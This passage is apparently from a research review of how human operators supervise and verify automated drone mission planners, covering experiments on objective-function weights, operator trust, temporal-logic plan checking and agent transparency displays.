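Human guidance probably also looked more valuable than it would be for an average recruit, because Cummings and colleagues excluded the 22 people who had not followed the prompts consistently, and these were the weaker performers. Their result is best read as an estimate of what a well-suited operator can add to this planner.

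Some of the advantage may have come from a weakness in the planner when prompts were frequent. The obedient operator's vehicles searched less area at the shorter intervals. The researchers thought this was probably because new tracking and attack tasks reached the vehicles sooner, leaving less time for searching. If so, an operator could accept one "better" schedule after another and end up searching less area. However, the effect of prompting rate on area searched was not significant overall, so this is only a possibility.

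### How a change of weights reverses a choice

An operator who keeps editing schedules in the same direction might prefer to change the objective function once. In the following example, a planner scores two schedules for the river mission on time, safety and targets covered. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better, so a schedule with little risk scores high on safety. The total is a weighted sum:

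total = (time weight × time) + (safety weight × safety) + (target weight × targets)

The planner first gives time a weight of 0.5 and safety a weight of 0.2. The operator then swaps those two weights, while the target weight stays at 0.3.

| | Time | Safety | Targets | Total when time matters most | Total when safety matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
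| Schedule B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Schedule A ranks first with the original weights, but schedule B does after the swap. The order changes when the time weight is about 0.36 and the safety weight about 0.34. By trying different weights before approving a schedule, the operator learns that A is faster because it takes more risks, and that the planner will propose it unless safety is weighted about as heavily as time.

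Now suppose an anti-aircraft gun has moved under B's route since the planner's information was last updated. B's true safety score is now 0.2, which lowers its true total to 0.41 when safety has the greatest weight, but the screen still shows 0.76. If an operator worried about risk increases the safety weight, the planner proposes the more dangerous schedule.

Changing the weights will not expose this error, because they only determine how much each figure counts. Errors in the constraints can be even harder to notice. If the software keeps drones five kilometres from the airfield instead of two, it discards every schedule that sends a drone between two and five kilometres from it. The operator never sees those schedules, though the best one may be among them.

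### Adjustable objectives in practice

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested adjustable weights with thirty people, ten for each of three versions of OPS-USERS. One version had a fixed objective function. The single-goal version let operators choose one priority at a time from a list of five: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The multiple-goal version let them select any combination.

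Selecting a goal set its weight to 1, and deselecting it reduced the weight to 0.05. For destroying hostile targets, deselecting the goal reduced the weight to zero so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission. The researchers avoided finer settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, as happened with the dial.

Each participant ran two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. For example, the operator at first had to cover as much area as possible and destroy nothing, but in the last five minutes the priority was to destroy all hostile targets.

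Overall mission performance did not differ significantly among the three versions. But operators with multiple goals were better than those with the fixed function at updating the status of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than either other group, though one of the comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance. At two points in the mission with changing rules, they replied to messages faster than operators with the fixed function, which suggests they had attention to spare. The extra controls did not measurably increase overall workload.

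Users of the single-goal version found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the main priority. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target in the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody using the other versions did. If the version made no difference, all three rule-breakers would land in the single-goal group only about 3% of the time. The interface is therefore a plausible cause, but three people are not much evidence.

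Clare and colleagues suggest that frequent switching made errors more likely. Operators limited to a single goal changed the objective function 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for those who could combine goals. If they wanted the vehicles to both track targets and save fuel, they had to keep alternating between the two goals. The researchers could not rule out inexperience, insufficient training or poor design as explanations for the errors. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a longer account of the experiment, also reports that operators pursued individual goals better but violated the rules.

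The design also relied on a preference setting to prevent attacks. The planner would not schedule an attack unless the operator selected "destroy hostile targets". Once that was selected, the only safeguard left was the operator's approval of the launch. A ban on attacks should be a constraint, so that changing priorities cannot remove it.

### Calibrated trust or more comfort?

Operators who could combine goals rated their confidence higher than the other two groups did. This could mean that their trust was better calibrated, if they had previously been too doubtful of a good planner. But the researchers did not measure whether operators accepted good schedules and refused bad ones, which would have been necessary to establish this. The simulation also offered few chances to catch bad data, because its sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm.

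Operators with multiple goals also rated their own performance higher than the other groups did, although their measured performance was not significantly different. They were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules, so their added confidence may have come more from feeling in control than from the quality of the plans. Their better awareness of the mission is an advantage, since an operator who knows which targets are hostile can better judge a schedule, but it doesn't help much with errors in the planner's fuel model or map.

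Some participants remained suspicious even with the new controls. One who could combine goals complained that "a lot is hidden from me in the decision making" and said they had to trick the planner into doing things. Another, limited to a single goal, could not understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle.

Clare and colleagues treat these complaints mainly as a problem of perception and observe that trust fell when a schedule seemed illogical, whatever its actual quality. But the complaints may have been partly justified. The planner's schedules were optimal only by its own objective function, and the consenters in the earlier experiment had found many more targets than the planner found without guidance. When a vehicle looked idle, there could have been a good reason for it to wait, or the planner could have missed an opportunity, and the operator could not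 find out which by changing the weights.

In an earlier experiment by Forest and others, summarised by Clare and colleagues, six people planned drone missions in advance, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. Some versions of the interface let them change the weights on target value, risk, missile use, distance and time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time. An interface with fixed weights produced the best plans by those two measures, but participants gave their highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control, and trusted its solutions more.

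The participants said afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered more than time and target value. A plan that scored worse by the experimenters' measures may therefore have served the participants' own goals better, which would mean that their trust was not misplaced. Linegang and colleagues described a similar mismatch between operator and planner, though here it was between participants and experimenters. The experiment had only six participants, which is too few to settle the matter.

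The thirty participants in the later experiment were students and researchers with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Clare and colleagues defend this choice by citing a previous OPS-USERS experiment in which military experience made no difference to performance or workload. That result is more reassuring about people's ability to operate the interface than about their ability to judge a plan, because the missions supplied the priorities and the researchers chose the five adjustable goals to match the measures of success. An experienced officer might be better at noticing a goal that nobody had written down, but these missions gave little opportunity for that.

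The experiment also does not show whether operators needed to adjust the objective function. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have chosen better weights than the designers of the fixed function did. In that case, a better fixed function might work as well for a mission whose priorities stay the same.

### Lowering trust to improve performance

In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) built a computer model of how an operator's trust changes during a mission. It represents the system's performance, the operator's perception of that performance, trust, interventions and workload, and the feedback and delays among them. For example, an operator who sees few new targets may lose trust in the planner and intervene more often. Good interventions improve the search, but each one takes time, and the operator may not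 see the improvement for some minutes.

The model was meant to let designers try out changes to the software or training without running a new experiment for each one. Clare checked the model against three existing sets of experimental data, used it to recommend changes, and then tested its predictions with new participants.

People who often played computer and video games were prone to trusting the planner too much. The system performed 10% better with gamers whom Clare had primed to start with less trust than with gamers primed to start with more. The model had accurately predicted this effect.

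This finding seems to conflict with the replanning study, in which people with gaming experience collaborated more with the planner and performed better. The two results could both be true if operators do better when they respond to the planner's prompts but worse when they leave its schedules and searches unchanged. On OPS-USERS, an operator who trusts the planner completely has little reason to send a vehicle to an area the software has neglected.

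Clare's result is stronger evidence about calibration than the confidence ratings are, because changing people's initial trust also changed how well the mission went. But the 10% difference is between gamers primed in opposite directions, so some of it may come from harm caused by encouraging trust. The benefit of scepticism also depends on the planner. Intervening helped here because people could improve on the planner's searches, but with a planner that searched better, the same priming might lead operators to interfere with good schedules.

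Priming also changes an operator's trust in the planner as a whole. It doesn't help the operator tell which of two schedules uses an outdated map, so an operator primed to be more doubtful still needs a way to check each schedule.

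## Checking plans against written requirements at the Air Force Research Laboratory

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to give operators a way to check individual plans. They used model checking, a technique for finding design errors in hardware and software. The operator writes down what the plan must achieve and avoid, and a program searches for any way the plan breaks those requirements. The result does not depend on how well the plan scores on the planner's objective function.

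Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu (2014) explain in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that the technique might suit drones because operators struggle with the timing of tasks spread over several aircraft, much as designers of computer systems struggle to foresee interactions among many components.

### From a map to an answer

A model checker needs a finite model of how the drones can move and a set of requirements in a formal language. In Humphrey and colleagues' example, several drones monitor a road network and must stay out of restricted zones. The model limits the drones' positions to a finite list of points. The researchers placed points 1.5 km apart along each road, the distance a drone covers in one minute at 90 km/h, and eight points half a kilometre from each waypoint, at 45-degree intervals to represent different directions of approach.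 In each one-minute step, a drone either stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point.

A state of the model is the position of every drone at one step. Each state is labeled with the facts that are true in it, such as "a drone is at waypoint 1" or "a drone is inside a restricted zone". A path from state to state is one possible history of the mission. The requirements can refer only to the labels, so they cannot include a fact that has no label, such as whether anyone on the ground can hear the drone.

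Humphrey and colleagues write the requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time. It uses the ordinary symbols ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "implies", and adds four operators:

- □p: p is true now and at every later step.
- ◇p: p is true now or at some later step.
- ○p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

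The researchers list patterns that cover many drone missions. The table applies the main ones to the river mission. In the table, p means "a drone is at the north bridge", q means "a drone is at the wood" and r means "a drone is at the south bridge", except that in the safety pattern p means "a drone is within two kilometres of the airfield".

| Pattern | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □¬p | No drone ever comes within two kilometres of the airfield |
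| Coverage | ◇p ∧ ◇q ∧ ◇r | Drones visit both bridges and the wood, in any order |
| Recurrent coverage | □◇p ∧ □◇r | Drones keep returning to both bridges |
| Sequencing | ◇(p ∧ ◇(q ∧ ◇r)) | A visit to the north bridge, then one to the wood, then one to the south bridge |
| Avoidance | ¬q U p | No drone visits the wood before one has visited the north bridge |
| Sequencing with avoidance | (¬q U p) ∧ (¬r U q) ∧ ◇r | As for sequencing, but with no early visits to the wood or the south bridge |

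The checker then tracks the drones' positions and which parts of a requirement are still outstanding, and explores every combination of the two that the model allows. If no path breaks the requirement, the result is "satisfied". Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the violation. For a requirement such as ◇p, the counterexample is a path that loops forever without reaching a state where p holds.

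For the river plan that left the north bridge unwatched from 01:10 to 01:36, a counterexample would list each drone's position minute by minute and end just after 01:30, with no drone at the bridge. But the checker finds this gap only if the requirement includes the 20-minute limit. The recurrent coverage pattern, □◇p, sets no limit on the time between visits, so a plan that sent a drone to the bridge once an hour forever would satisfy it.

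Plain LTL has no clock, so the limit has to appear as a count of steps. With one-minute steps, the requirement becomes "at every step, a drone is at the bridge now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on through 21 alternatives. Signal temporal logic (STL), a related language with numerical time limits, needs only one short formula for a three-hour mission:

G[0,160] F[0,20] p

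Here G means "always" and F means "eventually", so at every minute from 0 to 160, a drone must be at the bridge within the next 20 minutes. Humphrey and colleagues expected drone missions to need languages that can express probabilities and hard time limits like this one.

### A formula that allows the wrong route

Suppose an operator wants a drone to look at three waypoints in the order w1, w2, w3. The obvious formula is the sequencing pattern:

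◇(w1 ∧ ◇(w2 ∧ ◇w3))

Humphrey and colleagues point out that the route w2, w1, w2, w3 satisfies the formula, which requires visits in the right order but does not forbid an extra visit to w2 at the start. If w2 is a village where somebody may telephone a warning to w1, the early visit ruins the mission, and the plan fails validation even though it passes verification.

For an operator who wants a stricter order, the researchers suggest sequencing with avoidance:

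(¬w2 U w1) ∧ (¬w3 U w2) ∧ ◇w3

The part (¬w2 U w1) forbids any visit to w2 before w1, so it excludes the unwanted route. Likewise, (¬w3 U w2) forbids any visit to w3 before w2. Humphrey and colleagues note that the stricter formula still allows repeat visits, which an operator can rule out with another requirement.

| Visits | Sequencing | Sequencing with avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
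| w2, w1, w2, w3 | Satisfied | Violated |
| w1, w3, w2 | Violated | Violated |
| Three drones reach w1, w2 and w3 at the same moment | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The last row is a trap for anyone planning for several aircraft. In these formulas, "w1" means that any drone is at w1, and "eventually" includes the present. Three drones that arrive at the same moment thus satisfy both versions of "w1, then w2, then w3". An operator who wants the visits to follow one another has to add the "next" operator:

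◇(w1 ∧ ○◇(w2 ∧ ○◇w3))

People trained in logic make such mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after attending a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed. The team then ran four rounds of surveys over two years, three with students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. Errors were most common when participants translated English into LTL, which is what an operator with a mission in mind has to do.

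### VTASC and the SPEC tool

The Air Force Research Laboratory designed its Verifiable Task Assignment and Scheduling Controller (VTASC) so that operators would not have to work with formal logic. VTASC used Vigilant Spirit, the laboratory's experimental control station for supervising several drones, to connect a freely chosen set of requirements to NuSMV, a model checker developed at universities. Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, the final report on three years of work on operator displays.

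The operator drew each drone's route on the left of two screens as a series of waypoints, with a speed and altitude for each leg and loitering where needed. The operator wrote the requirements on the right screen, in the Specification Pattern Editor and Checker (SPEC). Software then turned the routes into a finite model, added the requirements and sent both to NuSMV.

In SPEC, the operator built a statement by dragging fixed English words and phrases, called tokens, into an editing window. Clicking on the map inserted a place or object, such as a building, a stretch of road, a restricted zone or a vehicle. The operator could save a finished statement and adapt it for a later mission. Each statement followed a pattern that the software could convert into temporal logic. One pattern was "property P always happens at least once every t minutes". An operator on the river mission would set P to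 "a drone is at the north bridge" and t to 20, and would not see the 21 alternatives.

The designers chose fixed tokens partly to show operators which kinds of requirement the software could check and partly to prevent typing errors. But this meant the software could not check a requirement without a matching pattern. Tokens about places and times could not express "do not let the drivers learn our timetable". They also could not express other implicit goals, such as staying hidden from the enemy, unless the operator first restated those goals in terms of places and times.

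Hughes and colleagues designed SPEC around a convoy escort mission. In-house staff who had evaluated multi-drone technology talked through such a mission while a researcher noted their reasoning. The scenario included changes to the convoy's route and times when the available drones could not do everything at once.

Six people later tried the finished tool. After training, they wrote requirements for three drones escorting a convoy through a city and made routes to meet those requirements. Their comments were generally positive, but they wanted more feedback from the model checker. They also sometimes found the wording of the patterns hard to understand and had trouble with the menu for filling in a pattern's variables.

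The menu is an ordinary usability problem, but the wording matters more because an operator who misreads a pattern checks the plan against the wrong requirement. For example, if "visit w2 after w1" allows an earlier visit to w2 and the operator assumes it doesn't, the result "satisfied" can make a bad plan look safe. Hughes and colleagues suggested adding a picture of each pattern to its text, and explaining where and how a plan broke a requirement. They did not measure whether the tool improved plans, and recommended an experiment to find out what benefit, "if any", model checking brings.

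VTASC is also only indirect evidence about distrust of automated planners, because the operators made the routes themselves and SPEC checked them. The laboratory eventually wanted to add an automatic planner that would generate routes from the same requirements, but it had not yet done so. With such a planner, any mistake in the requirements would affect both the routes and the check. The requirements would be a more independent test of a planner like OPS-USERS, because the operator would write them without reference to the planner's weighted score.

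### The 2019 experiment

In *An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning*, Rothwell and Patzek (2019) ran the kind of experiment that the SPRINT report had called for. They developed and refined a prototype that let people specify mission goals for a model checker without learning temporal logic, then compared mission planning with and without the tool.

Planning was more accurate with the tool but took longer. Participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ between the two conditions, which is encouraging because writing requirements is an extra task that they might have found burdensome. However, similar ratings do not prove that the effort was equal, and longer planning time is itself a drawback for a busy operator.

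Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of both effects, and Rothwell and Patzek's abstract gives only their direction. It also depends on when the check takes place. If the tool adds two minutes before take-off, the delay is worth accepting to catch a drone that will miss its slot at the bridge. In the MIT experiments, where operators could receive a new schedule every 30 seconds, four more prompts would have arrived during a two-minute check. An operator could still benefit from the tool during a flight by writing the requirements beforehand and letting the software check each new schedule against them, so that only the search took time.

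The abstract mentions neither trust nor approval. The greater accuracy it reports is in making plans, which is a different task from approving a machine's plan. A tool that marks a plan "satisfied" might help a doubtful operator accept a good plan, but it might also lead an operator to stop looking for problems that the requirements don't cover. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving people finished plans from an automated planner, some with faults that break a written requirement and some with faults that don't, and recording which ones they approve.

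### Explaining a fault and suggesting a repair

The SPEC testers wanted more feedback, something an earlier Italian checker had offered. *Exploiting Automatic Validation in Human Mission Planning* (Torasso and Torta, 2011) describes this checker, which came from SMAT-F1, an industrial research project on using drones to monitor territory for civil purposes. As in VTASC, a person made the plan. The software reported flaws while the operator was still specifying the plan and, when it could, explained them and suggested fixes. Torasso and Torta call this validation, but in this report's terms it is verification.

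A counterexample contains the facts an operator needs, but in an inconvenient form. For the river plan, it would be a list of four positions for every minute up to 01:31. An explanation would give the cause: drone 3 leaves the north bridge at 01:10 to refuel, and its replacement, drone 2, is still over the wood at 01:30. A suggested repair might bring drone 2 to the bridge six minutes earlier and shorten its search of the wood. The operator can then see the choice between more searching and an unbroken watch on the bridge, which would not be clear from the word "violated" alone.

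An operator may accept a suggested repair without noticing its drawbacks. For example, moving drone 2 could leave part of the wood unsearched, and the repaired plan would still pass if no requirement mentions that part. Torasso and Torta did an initial evaluation of their system on several scenarios that could arise when checking a plan. This tested the software's answers but not how people would respond to them.

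*A Planning Pipeline for Large Multi-Agent Missions* (Chandarana, Meszaros and Allen, 2019) describes a NASA system that let people define a drone's flight path with hand gestures and speech. In the last stage before flight, which the paper calls validation and verification, the operator puts on a virtual-reality headset, views the path from any angle against the terrain and a map of risks, and can grab the path to change it. Unlike the Air Force Research Laboratory's approach, this stage contains no written requirements.

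In the terms used here, this is validation by eye, and its strengths are almost the opposite of SPEC's. Someone looking at the path may notice that it passes low over a school, even if no requirement forbids that. But a headset view of a path gives little help in checking a rule about how often four drones together visit a bridge. An operator could use both methods, reading SPEC's counterexamples to check timing and looking at the routes for anything the requirements left out.

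Chandarana and colleagues' software also changes the operator's path when necessary to keep its risk below a set limit. In their example, the operator drew a straight diagonal line, and the software bent it around an area of higher risk. So the viewing stage also lets operators see how the software changed their plan.

### What the model leaves out

A model checker's result is certain only for the model. Humphrey and colleagues treat a drone as being in a restricted zone only when it is at one of the model's points inside the zone. Their road points are 1.5 km apart, so a zone one kilometre wide can lie between two neighbouring points. A drone flying at 90 km/h would spend 40 seconds crossing it, and the plan would still pass the check for avoiding all restricted zones. A margin around each zone would solve this. Closer points would too, but they would increase the number of states to search.

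Both Air Force models simplify how aircraft fly. Humphrey and colleagues neglect acceleration, and VTASC assumed that drones turn instantly and climb or descend in straight lines. The standard formula for the radius of a level turn shows when this matters:

radius = speed² ÷ (9.81 × tangent of the bank angle)

At 90 km/h and a bank of 30 degrees, a drone's turn radius is about 110 metres, which matters little on a map with a two-kilometre exclusion circle. At 300 km/h and the same bank, it is about 1.2 km. A drone flying at that speed would enter a restricted zone if it started a right-angled turn at a waypoint one kilometre short of it, but the drone in the model would stay outside because it turns on the spot.

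Uncertainty is harder to add. The models leave out events that may or may not happen, such as a headwind or a truck leaving the road. A plan that leaves a drone with exactly its required fuel reserve passes, even though a slight headwind would break the requirement. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and suggest richer models and methods that react to changes in the environment. An operator can't tell from a result of "satisfied" whether the plan has a wide margin or none.

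Even a formula that matches the operator's intention can fail to rule out a collision. In another of Humphrey and colleagues' examples, four drones approach a waypoint at the same moment from four directions, to give four views of a target. If they fly at the same altitude, they must keep apart. The formula requires that no two drones share a point until all four are at the waypoint, so the requirement stops applying when the drones are closest together.

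### Why checking a plan takes less computing than making one

Humphrey and colleagues used the model checker to generate plans. They gave it, in effect, the claim that no plan can satisfy the operator's requirements. If the claim is false, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a plan that satisfies them.

The time this took depended heavily on the algorithm. In one problem, four drones on a five-by-five grid had to approach a point together from different directions, with four rules of the form "these two drones never share a position". NuSMV needed 492 seconds with one algorithm and 0.277 seconds with another. The slower algorithm uses binary decision diagrams, which compactly describe whole sets of states. The faster one turns the search into a large logical formula and uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true.

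Grid size accounts for part of the difficulty. Four drones have 65,536 possible combinations of positions on a four-by-four grid and 390,625 on a five-by-five grid, about six times as many. On the larger grid, the slower algorithm took 492 seconds instead of 10.5, about 47 times as long, while the faster one took 0.277 seconds instead of 0.076. The slower algorithm, which was based on decision diagrams, became the faster one when the researchers dropped the rules that kept the drones apart, so a designer could not rely on the same method being quicker for every mission.

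None of these times measures how long an operator would wait for a check of a finished plan. Making a plan means searching among all the positions the drones could occupy, whereas a finished plan fixes where each drone will be. A three-hour mission with one-minute steps is then a single path of about 180 states. Checking that path should be much faster than finding it, provided that the drones keep to the plan. In OPS-USERS they do not, because they trade tasks among themselves after the operator has approved the list. A checker would have to include every trade they might make, and so repeat much of the original search.

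A plan from a model checker may satisfy every requirement and still be wasteful. In further tests, Humphrey and colleagues compared plans by the longest route that any of the four drones had to fly. The decision-diagram algorithm generally returned plans with much longer routes than the satisfiability solver did. A third method looked for the plan whose longest route was shortest, but it could handle only fairly short lists of requirements in a reasonable time. The researchers cared about route length because, in their experience, operators dislike slow software and "will reject solutions that are poor", though they give no figures for such rejections. Operators are right to reject a needlessly long plan, even if it is certified to meet its requirements.

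### Can people judge a written requirement?

One safeguard against the problem in the w1–w2–w3 example is to have the operator read the requirements before relying on them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this. Sixty-two adults, some of them familiar with formal methods, saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of STL requirements for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the requirements would win the game, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet them.

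Participants were right 45% of the time. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed the blue team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. An operator with the same habits would approve requirements that bad plans could meet, and then trust those plans because they had passed the check.

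Participants more familiar with formal methods did only modestly better, and they were particularly prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on SPEC, whose main attraction is that operators work in English. The evidence isn't conclusive, because SPEC's operators build statements about a mission they know, while Siu and colleagues' participants interpreted statements written by somebody else, and most came from the general public.

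Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with a teaching method. They assigned 55 people to three groups, and each person judged whether ten specifications for a similar game were valid. The first group just answered. The second had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that met it before calling it invalid. The third group did the same, and software told them whether each route met the specification.

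Average accuracy was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. Participants now chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing would have given them about 50%, which makes the rise from 45% less impressive. The scoring may also have hidden some benefit of the software's feedback, because people in that group could give up and guess after three failed attempts at a route, and Hurley and colleagues counted all such guesses as wrong. Still, an operator can draw three winning routes and miss a fourth that loses. For example, an operator who tried w1, w2, w3 on the sequencing formula would see that route win and might never think of starting at w2.

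In both experiments, a computer could have found the losing routes by itself because the researchers had defined winning exactly. A commander's intention has no such definition, but software can still find the doubtful routes and show them to someone who knows what the commander wants.

### Newer tools for writing requirements

Several recent tools work this way. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes an STL Debugger, which its developers used to write formal definitions of dangerous situations for self-driving cars. The user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it means, and revises it if they differ from what the user intended. The developers found that they needed the tool too, even though they have backgrounds in logic. This fits Greenman and colleagues' finding that experienced researchers make errors similar to students'.

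*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the person to write formulas. The person labels example sequences of events as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, and the software works out a formula in a version of LTL for finite sequences. For the three waypoints, the example w2, w1, w2, w3 would be enough to separate the two readings. If the operator rejects it, the plain sequencing formula is wrong, and if the operator accepts it, the stricter one is wrong. The method depends on showing the right examples and on the operator being able to recognize a bad route by looking at it. An operator might miss a late arrival in an example timetable for four drones, just as they would in a plan.

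Aerospace engineers face a related problem when requirements don't state timing. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) converts such sentences into templates with a separate entry for timing, filled by a word such as "immediately", "next", "eventually", "always" or "until". "Return to base when fuel is low" would have to become "immediately return" or "eventually return". On the river mission, only the second version would let a drone finish watching a truck before it turns for home.

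Other systems automatically translate a drone operator's ordinary language into temporal logic. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) does so for missions with many robots. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps safety requirements fixed but may relax task goals when no plan can meet them all. Separating safety requirements from goals avoids the weakness in the MIT interface, where a change of priorities could remove a ban on attacks. But relaxing goals means that the plan may satisfy a weaker requirement than the operator stated. If the software changes "every 20 minutes" to "every 30 minutes" because the drones need fuel, the operator needs to see the new number before approving the plan.

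## Experiments that show operators the planner's reasoning

Operators can test a plan against a written requirement without knowing how the planner arrived at it. Other researchers, mainly in the US Army and Australia, showed operators more of the planner's reasoning and counted how often they accepted good plans and rejected bad ones. Seeing the reasoning usually led people to accept more good plans, but its effect on how often they rejected bad ones varied between experiments.

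### Three levels on one screen

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a three-level model of what a planner's interface should show. Level 1 covers the planner's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasons for those actions, including the constraints the planner considered and the trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 covers what the planner predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

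In this example, a guard at a military base has seen an intruder, and the planner offers two plans for finding him. The guard and Plan B are invented. The statements about Hawk (an aircraft) and Panther (which travels by road) follow an experimental screen described in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department.

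| Level | What the screen adds | What the operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: actions | Plan A sends Hawk and Panther. Plan B sends a slower aircraft with a better camera. A map shows the routes. | Panther is already guarding the main gate |
| 2: reasoning | Time has the greatest weight. Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians. | The planner values speed more than the commander does |
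| 3: predictions | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly on the base road | Panther will still arrive too late to help |
| 3: uncertainty | The length of the search is uncertain, and the planner assumes it will be short | Hawk may run out of fuel if the man hides |

Level 2 could fill the gap in MiDAS. On the coastal mission, for example, a list of the planner's weights would have shown the operator that the planner was saving fuel.

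Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might manage with just the proposed action and its predicted outcome, instead of all three levels. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this, or whether time pressure would reduce the benefits of transparency.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but in odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues found no clearly best way to show such figures, though they favoured graphics and ranges over single probabilities. They also recommended that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That advice could work against an operator whose job is to look for reasons to refuse a plan, since "95% likely to succeed" is more reassuring than "fails one time in twenty".

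### The IMPACT control station

Chen and colleagues applied the model to IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator directs aircraft, ground vehicles and boats to defend a base. The operator calls a "play" (a template for a common manoeuvre), often with a short spoken command. The software can also suggest a play. The software then works out a plan, and the operator decides whether to use it.

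For level 2, they borrowed Kilgore and Voshell's ecological displays, such as icons sized to show how well a vehicle suits a task. For level 3, they proposed a timeline with a row for each vehicle, so the operator could see how long each part of a plan would take and whether it clashed with other plans. Wide margins around a projected path would show that the vehicle might not follow it exactly.

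The screen with Hawk and Panther, which Stowers and others tested in 2016, had a tile called "Projected Plan Success" for comparing two plans. It showed how much weight the planner gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. At higher levels of transparency, it also showed how well each plan was predicted to do on each of these. An operator could see, for example, that Plan A was better on time and Plan B on sensor coverage, which a single total score would hide. Operators could use the tile to understand the planner's priorities but not to change them, unlike the adjustable objectives in the MIT experiments.

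*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports on this interface, which its designers assessed with brief exposures to the screen, a focus group and an experiment. Performance and participants' reliance on key parts of the interface improved as the screen showed more, but usability appeared to fall when it showed uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, participants correctly accepted the planner's recommendation most often when they saw reasons, predictions and uncertainty together, and least often when they saw only reasons. The paper did not give enough statistics to show whether chance could explain those differences.

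*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes an evaluation of IMPACT's Task Manager, a separate display for tracking the vehicles' jobs. The display contained the essential information, but operators had to open each task to see some of it, so the designers moved important details to the top level. Kilgore and Voshell had criticized pop-up windows for the same reason. The evaluation did not measure whether operators chose better plans.

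### An experiment in which both rates rose

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants supervised a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, the planner recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level.

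The plan was wrong because of information from outside the planner, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of which mattered. A participant could therefore catch a bad plan by remembering a message and noticing that the planner had not taken it into account.

At the lowest level, the screen showed only the basic plan. The middle level added the planner's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed uncertainty, for example by making one wedge see-through and adding a sentence to warn that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

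Bhaskara's review gives the rates for the two higher levels and the increases between levels. Together they imply the following figures for all three.

| | Basic plan | Reasons added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Bad plans rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |

The last row takes into account that five plans in eight were good. Accepting every plan would have been right 62.5% of the time, and participants who saw only the basic plan did little better. Showing reasons alone increased the acceptance of good plans. Adding uncertainty made no significant further difference to that, but it raised the rejection of bad plans by another 14 percentage points.

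Participants took no longer to decide at the higher levels and did not report a higher workload. They trusted the planner's choices more at the highest level than at the lowest. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because everything the planner displayed was accurate.

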